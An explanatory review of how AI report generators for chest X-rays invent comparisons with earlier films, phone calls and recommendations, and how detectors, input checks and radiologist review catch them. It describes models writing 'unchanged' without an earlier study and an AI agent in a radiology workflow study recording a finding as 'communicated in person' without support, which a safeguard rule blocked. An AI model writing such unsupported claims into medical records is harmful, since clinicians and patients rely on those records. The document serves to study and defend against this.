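Bannur and colleagues tested what the earlier study contributes by removing it, either in testing alone or in both training and testing. They did the same with the comparison section. All 2,181 test cases came from MIMIC-CXR patients who had an earlier study, and radiologists had made comparisons in 91.8% of the reports. The language model Llama 3 identified these comparisons, and it was right 98% of the time in a check on 100 MIMIC-CXR reports.

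| Available in training | Available in the test | Reports with a comparison | Macro-F1 for 14 conditions | Sentences confirmed by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and section | Study and section | 85.6% | 43.7 | 52.6% |
| Study and section | Section only | 72.9% | 39.2 | 51.5% |
| Study and section | Study only | 71.2% | 39.9 | 47.9% |
| Study and section | Neither | 38.6% | 35.8 | 45.5% |
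| Section only | Section only | 82.8% | 40.0 | 52.5% |
| Study only | Study only | 86.4% | 41.9 | 52.7% |
| Neither | Neither | 75.8% | 39.3 | 50.6% |

The model that never had either input made comparisons in 75.8% of its reports, close to the background rate of 75% that Bannur and colleagues give for the dataset. The model trained with both inputs made comparisons in 38.6% of its reports when it received neither, a relative reduction of 49%.

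The training objective explains the difference. In MIMIC-CXR, 64.2% of MAIRA-2's training examples came with an earlier study. Suppose radiologists make comparisons in 92% of those reports, as they did in the test cases, and in 40% of the others, which is roughly what *LLM-RG4* found for single-view reports with no earlier report. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart has the lowest loss if it makes comparisons at the average rate:

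$$0.642 \times 92\% + 0.358 \times 40\% \approx 73\%$$

A model that is told whether an earlier study is present has the lowest loss at a rate of 92% for one group and 40% for the other. The measured rate was 75.8% when the model trained without the inputs, and the rates were 85.6% and 38.6% when it trained with them. The match is partly luck, because MAIRA-2 also trained on two other collections and all the test patients had an earlier study. But the calculation shows why a model has to train on patients with and without an earlier study. If every training example included an earlier film, the model would have no examples of what to write without one.

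It also suggests why the rate did not fall to zero. For some patients, the radiologist had an earlier study on the screen that is missing from the collection, so the model still learns to make comparisons without an earlier image. About half of MAIRA-2's training examples also came from the private US collection that does not link a patient's studies.

A parallel experiment with the lateral view supports this explanation. A model trained without the lateral view and the technique section mentioned a lateral view in 36.1% of its reports. A model trained with both, but given neither when it was tested, mentioned one in only 5.1%. If the data has no lateral view for a study, the technologist probably never took one, so the radiologist had no reason to mention it. Comparisons might fall as far if developers also removed them from the reports of patients who have no earlier study in the data,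 as *LLM-RG4* does.

### A comparison section can stand in for a comparison

When MAIRA-2 received the comparison section but not the earlier study, it still made comparisons in 72.9% of its reports. The section shows that an earlier film exists but does not describe its findings. A hospital that fills in this section automatically should therefore do so only after the model has received the earlier film.

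The model trained and tested with the section alone made comparisons in 82.8% of its reports, almost as often as the full model. Radiologists' reports supported 52.5% of its sentences, compared with 52.6% for the full model. The earlier study clearly helped with diagnosis, raising macro-F1 by 3.7 points, but it did not make the average sentence more likely to be right. These percentages cover all sentences, so the comparisons may have improved even though the overall figure did not. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that the model may rely on shortcuts in the text rather than fully using the extra images.

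MAIRA-2 also reported invented changes in patients for whom it had no earlier study. In one example, the comparison section stated that there was no comparison, yet MAIRA-2 called the aorta "unchanged". The automatic check still rated every sentence in that report as correct. In another, the indication mentioned a previous pneumothorax. MAIRA-2 reported that the pneumothorax had cleared and marked its location with a box around the whole right lung.

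Lim and colleagues measured a 17.4% hallucination rate for MAIRA-2 on single films. This is lower than the 38.6% in Bannur and colleagues' test, but the two tests counted different things. Bannur and colleagues also used patients who had earlier studies and withheld those studies from the model, so tubes and other clues probably remained on many of the films. The model still received the indication, unlike in the Seoul test. Both tests show that a model trained with earlier studies still writes unsupported claims when those studies are missing.

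### The C-SRRG experiment

Kang and colleagues tested the same idea on structured reports in October 2025. Their system, C-SRRG, gives a model all the current views, the indication, the technique, and up to two earlier studies with their reports. The researchers fine-tuned three medical models with and without this context. On the main test set for findings, the context raised an F1 score for clinical content by 1.4 points for CheXagent-3B, 3.2 for MedGemma-4B and 5.0 for Lingshu-7B.

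Because of memory limits, the models could not always process the earlier images. CheXagent and Lingshu accepted only two images per patient. If the current examination had a frontal and a lateral view, there was presumably no room for an earlier image, and any comparison would have had to rely on the old report.

The researchers measured temporal hallucination, their term for invented comparisons, only with MedGemma-4B. They trained one version on single images and another with the full context, then tested both without context. A report counted as a hallucination if it contained any of 33 words or phrases, such as "new", "stable", "since" or "increased".

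| Section | Trained without context | Trained with context | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) | 12.2 points | 53% |
| Impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) | 18.0 points | 41% |

The paper reports reductions of "12.2%" and "18.0%", but these are percentage points. As relative reductions, they are similar to MAIRA-2's 49%.

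The improvement did not reduce accuracy on findings. When tested without context, the version trained with context scored 0.5 points higher for findings on the main test set, but 1.1 points lower for impressions. The test also withheld the indication, so the model cannot have copied the remaining matches from it. The keyword list, like others, will produce some false alarms and miss some comparisons, and Kang and colleagues do not report checking it against human readers.

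The experiment also does not show whether the model's comparisons are correct when it has an earlier study, because the hallucination count covers only reports written without one.

### Are the comparisons correct?

Reversing the order of two films is a simple way to test whether a model compares them. If an effusion grew between Monday and Friday, it should appear to shrink when Friday's film comes first. The model should therefore swap "improved" and "worsened" but leave "stable" unchanged. A model that has only learned which answer usually goes with a large effusion will fail this test.

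In *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that classify five conditions as improved, stable or worsened. They used MS-CXR-T, in which radiologists labeled the changes, and weighted the three answers equally in the score. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline.

| Classifier | Correct in true order | Correct in reversed order | Correct in both |
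|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 60.1% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| MLRG | 60.2% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| BioViL-T with inversion training | 64.1% | 63.7% | 57.4% |
| Always answering "stable" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

BioViL-T was right with the films in both orders only 42.2% of the time, not much more often than a program that doesn't use the films. It did worst on pneumothorax, at 22.7%, and best on edema, at 56.3%. The low pneumothorax score is worrying because a mistaken "improved" could delay treatment.

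Ko and colleagues improved the results by also training on reversed pairs, with the labels swapped to match. At a private hospital, this raised BioViL-T's score for both orders from 30.7% to 54.6%. Even models that read the films perfectly would not reach 100%, because radiologists disagree about borderline changes, there are no common criteria for "stable", and recovery is not always the reverse of getting worse.

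These models choose one of three labels, whereas a report generator also decides which changes to mention. A generator could do better by mentioning only obvious changes, or worse by copying from the previous report. MLRG comes from a report generation system, but Ko and colleagues tested it as a classifier.

MedGemma 1.5, a model that writes text, shows a similar weakness. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), it identified the direction of change in 59% of cases with the films in the true order and 24% with the order reversed, as one would expect from a model that often gives the same answer either way. CheXthought-VLM, trained on spoken reasoning collected from 501 radiologists as they read chest X-rays, scored 95% and 87%.

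That is the most encouraging result so far, but a model that compares two films well can still produce false comparisons when given only one. The CheXthought data could even make this error more likely. Its 45,272 studies come from 18,046 patients, so at most 60% of them have an earlier study of the same patient in the collection. Yet 84% of the radiologists' explanations refer to change or stability over time. Some of these references probably came from the original clinical notes, which a model may not receive.

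### Where comparisons go wrong

Some errors would matter in patient care. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which the general-purpose model Qwen3.5 reported that a previously described PICC line was no longer visible. According to the radiologist, the line was still there, with its tip in the superior vena cava. In an example from *LoMeVQA* (2026), a set of questions about successive images, neither of two films showed any acute disease. Lingshu-7B answered that the patient had improved significantly, and based this on a severely enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs on the first film, which showed neither.

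Access to both films may not be enough for a model to learn to compare them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that reports changes and draws a box around each one. Versions that received both films but no training on where findings are located failed entirely at detecting change. The full model detected changes in the heart much better than changes in the lungs.

Copying from the earlier report is easier for a model than comparing the films. *AnchorDiff* (2026) notes that a model can list more of the expected abnormalities by copying or paraphrasing earlier findings. This works while the patient is stable, but if an effusion has drained since the last film, copying produces "small left effusion, unchanged" for a patient who no longer has one. Bannur and colleagues always removed the earlier image and report together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two MAIRA-2 used.

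*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) describes a test that replaced a patient's scans with another patient's to see how much the model used them. Reports generated from the correct scans scored only 0.026 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model seems to have relied mostly on the patient's earlier report. The researchers then hid that report in some training examples and added a penalty meant to make the model use the images. The scans' contribution rose to 0.039, but report quality fell by 1.5%.

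No one appears to have published an equivalent test for chest X-rays. It would be useful for safety as well as research, because a hospital's software could retrieve the wrong patient's film or an outdated one. A good model would detect that the two chests do not match, but one that relies on the accompanying text might still write "unchanged", and the radiologist could not tell from the draft that there had been a mix-up.

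The version of Harrison.ai's reporting model used in clinical products reads each study separately and then compares the two sets of findings, according to the developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). This prevents the old report from influencing the reading of the new film, but if the model reads the two films inconsistently, it can report a change that didn't happen. Suppose a model detects a faint, unchanged effusion on 80% of films, and its misses on the two films are independent. It will detect the effusion on only one of the two films in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, and report it as new or resolved. In practice the rate should be lower, because an effusion that is hard to see on one film is often hard to see on the next.

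### Could a call log support the communication statement?

Communication statements need a different input. A hospital could record each call in a log, and software could copy the details into the report. A fixed template would be safer than a language model for this, since the sentence involves no interpretation. The template would add the sentence only if the log had an entry.

Timing is the main difficulty. A radiologist usually phones after seeing the finding, and by then the model may already have written its draft. The draft should therefore leave the field for recording the call empty, and the software should fill it in when someone logs the call. The log entry would also need to identify the examination and the finding, because a call about a misplaced tube does not show that anyone mentioned a pneumothorax.

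Training the report generator to write the sentence itself would require reports paired with logs, which MIMIC-CXR lacks. If a developer added an empty log field to the MIMIC-CXR reports, the model would learn that reports mention calls even when the log is empty, much as MAIRA-2 learned to make comparisons without an earlier study. A developer could avoid this by deleting communication statements from the training reports and using a template to add real ones to the generated reports.

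MAIRA-2, C-SRRG and TALON do not take a call log as input. The experiments with C-SRRG counted only comparisons, and those with MAIRA-2 counted only comparisons and mentions of the lateral view. Filling in the communication field from a call log therefore appears to be a proposal with no published results for chest X-ray drafts.

### Could guidelines and records support a recommendation?

For some recommendations, software could apply a published rule, such as the American College of Radiology's advice on CT for unexpected nodules in people aged 35 or older. The software would have to find the nodule on the film, take the patient's age from the record, and search the archive for earlier images. It could then write "CT suggested: indeterminate nodule, age 62, no earlier chest imaging found", and the radiologist could check each part.

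The recommendation would be only as reliable as the image findings and patient records behind it. If the model mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule, the rule will produce a plausible recommendation for an unnecessary scan. Records also have gaps. A patient whose record does not mention cancer may have been treated for it at another hospital, so the software should treat missing history as unknown.

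*GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* tests a language model on part of this process, choosing the next examination from the text of a report. This is easier than starting from a film, because the findings are already in writing. C-SRRG comes closer to the full task, since its models receive the indication and write impressions, which can include recommendations. But Kang and colleagues did not count recommendations or check whether the inputs supported them. A useful test would give a model the same film with different ages, histories and earlier studies, and check whether its advice changes when it should under the guideline.

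## Can unsupported claims be caught before a report is signed?

Every remedy so far leaves some unsupported claims in the drafts, so a hospital also needs a way to find them before a radiologist signs the report. The simplest and most promising check for comparisons and phone calls is to have software flag every comparison if the model received no earlier study, and every communication statement if nobody has logged a call.

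### Checking a draft against its inputs

Software can check for unsupported comparisons and communication statements without analyzing the image, because the check depends on what the model received. It needs only a list of the model's inputs and a way to recognize these statements in the text.

Recognizing unsupported claims is the difficult part. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drafts written without an earlier study contain a comparison. A keyword list that catches all 200 but also flags a third of the other 800 would produce about 267 false alarms, and radiologists might start to ignore it. A trained classifier should do better. The results from the one in *LLM-RG4* closely matched doctors' judgments on comparisons and communications.

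Software may be able to catch false claims about phone calls without a call log. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that drafts X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals. The model took a median of 3 seconds to write a draft, while radiologists who notified the clinical team about a pneumothorax did so a median of 24.5 minutes after the examination. A draft that already mentions such a call is therefore almost certainly wrong, so the software could delete every statement of this kind.

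Recommendations are harder to check because they don't all depend on the same input. A rule could flag "CT is advised" when the guideline depends on the patient's age and the model did not receive the age, but someone would have to write a rule for each guideline.

Once the model has an earlier film, the check passes every comparison, including the wrong ones. The software also has to match each logged call to the right examination and finding.

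*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matching matters. The study tested AI agents, which are language models that can look up records and write new entries, on 48 invented cases without images. In one case, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in the lung. The records contained no call about the clot, but the previous day's chest X-ray report said a radiologist had phoned about a pleural effusion. The agent correctly recorded that nobody had communicated the clot, but it added the effusion to the CT summary as "communicated in person". A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. A rule that only checked for a recorded call might have allowed it.

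The software applied 11 rules, including one that checked whether the records documented a claimed communication. It also rejected any claim about a report's or finding's status that no rule covered. In a third setup, a language model reviewed the entries that passed, checking, for example, whether the sources supported calling a finding "new". Six agents attempted each case, and most cases also had a version with a misleading document.

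| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic access controls only | 19.4% |
| Plus 11 rules | 16.7% |
| Plus rules and a language model | 13.2% |

The improvement from rules alone could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ranges from a reduction of 6.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.5. The full set of safeguards clearly helped, but between 64% and 68% of the actions it blocked would have done no harm. The agents could revise a blocked entry, but a radiologist would have to read every false alarm.

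The effect was modest partly because many errors had a real source. When a case included a misleading document, 58% of the erroneous statements cited it, so a rule that checks only whether a source exists would not stop those statements. Seven of the 43 misleading documents mentioned an earlier examination that was not available, much like a comparison section that names a film the report generator never receives.

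Unsupported claims are easier to catch in a draft written from a single film. The agents had many records they could misinterpret, but a model given one film has no evidence for a comparison, so the software has none to judge.

### Asking the model again

Other detectors look for claims that the model is unsure of. They have it write several reports on the same film, on the theory that it will repeat well-founded claims and vary the others. In Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, the method has four steps:

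1. The model writes one draft at a low temperature, a setting that favors its most probable words, and ten more at a higher temperature, so that they vary.
2. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first draft.
3. The software flags a sentence if too few do. The minimum was six for MedVersa and four for RaDialog, another report generator.
4. The software flags the whole draft if it contains several flagged sentences.

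The researchers set the thresholds on 300 cases and tested them on 208 others. RadFlag caught 28% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences, and 73% of its flags were correct. The figures for RaDialog were 24% and 71%. A sentence counted as hallucinated if the radiologist's report did not fully support it. GPT-4 also made that judgment, and it agreed with clinicians on 84% of the 547 sentences they checked.

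These results hardly cover comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues favored test cases whose reports contained few or none. RadFlag would probably miss most comparisons anyway. It tells GPT-4 to rate a sentence as partly supported if the sentence refers to an earlier examination and the draft it is checked against does not, and it counts partial support as support. "The heart is stable" could therefore pass even if none of the ten other drafts made a comparison.

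In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues generated ten extra reports per film and used the GREEN score to measure how closely the original draft agreed with each. GREEN counts added and omitted comparisons as errors, so a comparison that appears in only some of the reports lowers the agreement.

Withholding the 20% of RaDialog's drafts with the least agreement raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%. It also reduced the share of drafts that matched any of Banerjee and colleagues' 43 strings, while withholding drafts at random did not. The paper shows the size of that reduction only in graphs. Comparisons may not have caused the disagreement in the withheld drafts, since seriously ill patients tend to have both more comparisons and more findings to disagree about. A radiologist would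 also have to write the withheld reports without a draft, and comparisons could remain in the other 80%.

For single sentences, Wang and colleagues use a different formula:

$$U(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{|g(s)\cap g(r_t)|}{|g(s)|}\right)$$

Here, s is a sentence in the draft, r<sub>t</sub> is one of the T extra reports, and g extracts the clinical terms from a text, each with a label such as "present" or "absent". The uncertainty U is the share of the sentence's terms missing from an extra report, averaged over all T reports.

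The formula does not check whether the terms occur together. "The heart is unchanged" contains the terms "heart" and "unchanged". An extra report that reads "The heart is enlarged. The pacemaker is unchanged" contains both, so it would count as full support even though it does not state whether the heart has changed.

The most uncertain sentence in a RaDialog draft was also the least accurate one in 82.9% of cases, but some of this agreement comes from how the sentences were scored. When the extraction program found no terms in a sentence, such as "The patient is status post sternotomy", the researchers gave it both the highest possible uncertainty and the lowest possible accuracy. They reasoned that such sentences usually refer to earlier examinations that do not exist. This rule is useful for finding unsupported history, but it does not come from comparing the drafts, and it can be wrong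 because a film may show sternotomy wires.

The least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method misses hallucinations the model repeats consistently.

### Why a habit looks like certainty

Repeated sampling measures how likely the model is to make a claim, and training makes the model likely to write "unchanged" when radiologists often write it about similar films. Suppose a detector samples ten extra reports independently and flags any claim that fewer than six of them repeat. Unlike RadFlag, this detector counts an extra report as supporting a comparison only if that report makes the comparison too.

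| Claim in the draft | Chance that each extra report repeats it | Chance that the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart unchanged", a very common phrase for such films | 90% | 0.2% |
| "Heart unchanged", a fairly common phrase for such films | 60% | 37% |
| A real but faint rib fracture | 30% | 95% |

The detector nearly always flags the fracture, which a radiologist could confirm on the X-ray, but almost never flags the comparison the model makes most often. It is more useful for comparisons the model makes only occasionally.

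The sampling temperature also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues sampled MedVersa's extra reports at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words likelier. If the model assigns 60% to "unchanged" and 40% to "enlarged", this setting changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%. The chance of flagging "unchanged" then falls from 37% to 16%. A higher temperature would catch more habitual phrases but also flag more correct findings.

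Consistency checks can also fail for urgent findings. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.53 between uncertainty and the GREEN score across all of RaDialog's reports, so uncertain drafts tended to be worse. For patients with a pneumothorax, the correlation was only −0.08. A hospital could not rely on this method for drafts where an invented phone call would be most dangerous.

### Reading the model's internal values

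*ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses MedVersa's hidden states instead of extra reports. It splits each report into single claims and takes the hidden states, which are the model's internal values for each word, from one layer. A small neural network converts these values into a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network on reports for 231 patients and tested it on 58 others. GPT-4o supplied the labels by comparing each claim with the radiologist's report.

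ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.875, which means that a randomly chosen hallucinated claim had an 87.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen correct one. RadFlag reached 0.800 on the same claims. The ReXTrust paper also lists F1 scores for claims that contain particular words, none of which are comparison words. The score was 0.91 for "pneumonia" but only 0.62 for "pneumothorax" and 0.58 for "tube".

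The detector could also learn to accept lucky guesses. Its labels come from the radiologist's report, so it would learn which comparisons radiologists tend to make rather than which ones the inputs support.

This kind of detector also requires access to the model's internal values, which a hospital may not have if it buys a commercial product. A developer could build the detector into the product, but would probably have to retrain it whenever the report generator changed.

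### Checking the draft against the film

Image-based fact-checkers use separate programs to confirm or refute each claim. Hardy and colleagues adapted UniHD, a general-purpose fact-checker, to radiology, where its AUROC was only 0.657. A better fact-checker might catch more false findings, but none could confirm "unchanged" from one film. At best, it could report that one film is not enough to tell, which is already clear from the list of inputs.

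The phrase-level detector CLEAR, which Zou and colleagues presented in October 2026, tests whether a claim depends on the relevant part of the image. It splits the draft into phrases that a reader can assess on the film, and MAIRA-2 locates the image region for each phrase. CLEAR then blurs that region and has the report generator write a new report. If the phrase reappears with the region unreadable, the generator may not have used that region when it wrote the draft. CLEAR combines this evidence with a score for how well each phrase matches the image before and after blurring.

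CLEAR had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.80 on MIMIC-CXR reports from four models, while RadFlag had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70. Zou and colleagues also made a test set by altering one detail in correct phrases, such as the side, severity or presence of a finding. On the report phrases in that set, CLEAR reached 0.80 and RadFlag 0.77. None of the listed alterations added a comparison, phone call or recommendation.

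Blurring would be a poor test of whether the image supports a comparison. If the heart is blurred, the model may stop describing it and therefore drop the word "unchanged" too. The comparison would then seem to depend on the image, although the model never had a second image to compare.

| Detector | What it needs besides the draft | Evidence on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | Ten extra reports | Few in the test cases, and partial matches count as support |
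| Wang and colleagues | Ten extra reports | Fewer comparisons after withholding uncertain drafts |
| ReXTrust | The model's hidden states | No comparison words in the keyword results |
| CLEAR | The film and reports on blurred copies | Outside its definition of hallucination |

None of the four detectors appears to have separate results for communications or recommendations. They are better suited to misread findings, which an input check cannot catch, so a hospital could reasonably use both methods.

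### What studies of AI drafts have measured

The radiologist has to find whatever the software misses. Reader studies suggest that drafts save time without making reports less accurate overall. In a 2025 study described in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, the drafts cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Radiologists' sensitivity for a widened mediastinum also rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author disclosed employment with the model's developer.

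The choice of model limits what the study can show about unsupported claims. In Seoul, Lim and colleagues found such claims in only 0.3% of their ratings of AIRead's reports. If the drafts in the reader study were similar, the radiologists had almost no unsupported claims to catch. Repeating the experiment with MAIRA-2 on single films would be a much harder test.

Hwang and colleagues (2025) validated a generative model on several groups of patients. Radiologists rated 88.4% of its reports acceptable, a rate similar to that for radiologists' own reports, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The generated reports were less likely than radiologists' reports to be usable without revision, and most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider them reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports. An editorial quoted by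 AuntMinnie placed models at this level between residents and board-certified radiologists. These findings do not show how many of the generated reports contained unsupported claims.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) directly counts errors in sentences. Radiologists found at least one error in 12.3% of the reports drafted by MAIRA-X, a tool designed to follow patients over time, and in 11.0% of those written by radiologists. The difference is within the margin of error. The researchers sorted the errors into those about disease and those about lines and tubes, so the results don't show how many were false comparisons.

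The Northwestern study is more informative about ordinary practice, because radiologists used the drafts for real patients. The model received an earlier study, the time since that study and the reason for the examination, so many of its comparisons had some basis. Over about five months, radiologists used 11,980 drafts, and their average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. They edited the drafts before signing, and for chest X-rays the median number of word changes equaled 31% of the draft's length.

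Colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy between the two groups. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of an equal number written without them. But people can correct only the errors they notice, and a colleague who sees only the films and the report cannot tell whether a phone call took place.

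### Do radiologists overlook errors in drafts?

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers report on 20 chest CT scans, using either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors, such as false or missed findings. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could be due to chance.

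This is mildly reassuring, but the study included only 30 reports written with drafts, and about half of those drafts contained planted errors. The software also highlighted abnormal findings in the drafts, which would have drawn attention to many of the false ones. An invented phone call would not stand out this way unless the software highlighted communications too. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

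Experiments with mammograms give more reason for concern. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
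|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were categories from BI-RADS, a standard scale that links the appearance of a mammogram to advice such as routine screening, early follow-up or biopsy. A wrong category is therefore similar to an unsupported recommendation. The readers often adopted the wrong category even though they could see the mammogram. Radiologists might be at least as likely to accept a wrong recommendation if checking it meant searching the patient's record.

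AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a second experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at those cases. "No change from prior" could similarly discourage a radiologist from opening the earlier film, although neither experiment tested written reports.

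Faster reading may make unsupported claims harder to catch. In the prospective study *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, AI assistance cut the median time to produce a chest X-ray report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal films, it fell to 12 seconds. Twelve seconds may be long enough to confirm that the lungs are clear, but it leaves little time to open an old film or ask a colleague about a phone call.

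Radiologists can also come to trust drafts more as they use them. In the KARA-CXR study that Radiology Business describes, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays and accepted more drafts without revision as the study went on. The researchers interpret this as growing confidence. If the drafts did not improve during the study, some of the increase may have come from radiologists checking them less carefully.

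No published experiment appears to have planted invented comparisons, phone calls and recommendations in chest X-ray drafts and counted how many remained after review. Reviewers could catch some types more often than others. For example, a radiologist working alone knows whether they have phoned anyone, so an invented call might be easy to spot.

### Clinical use and responsibility

Northwestern was using drafts for X-rays by November 2023 and for CT scans by January 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025). Northwestern developed the X-ray model itself. Huang and colleagues describe regulatory approval as a possible next step for a related system that uses the drafts to identify urgent cases of pneumothorax.

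*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a different arrangement, in which a system called Janus-Pro-CXR receives the X-ray and a basic patient history, and a radiologist copies its draft into the reporting software. In the hospitals' usual workflow, junior doctors prepare the report and a senior doctor reviews and signs it. This second review helps catch misread films, but it may be less effective at catching an invented phone call, because the senior doctor could assume that the junior doctor made the call.

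Regulators that review commercial products such as Aidoc's First Read could test for unsupported text by requiring developers to run the products without an earlier study, call log or patient history. Separate rates of unsupported comparisons, communications and recommendations would be more informative than an overall acceptability score.

The doctor who signs a report is generally responsible for it, even if a model wrote the first draft. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a debate at the society's 2025 meeting on whether AI should interpret chest X-rays without a radiologist. If hospitals allowed this, software would have to remove any mention of a call that never happened, because nobody would check the report before the treating doctor read it.

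Doctors can take responsibility for a draft more easily if they know what the model received. The reporting screen could show "one frontal film, no earlier study, no call logged" above the text and highlight any sentence that conflicts with it. Northwestern's software already records each draft, the final report and the time spent on it. A hospital that also stored the model's inputs could count how many unsupported claims its radiologists remove and how many remain in the reports they sign.
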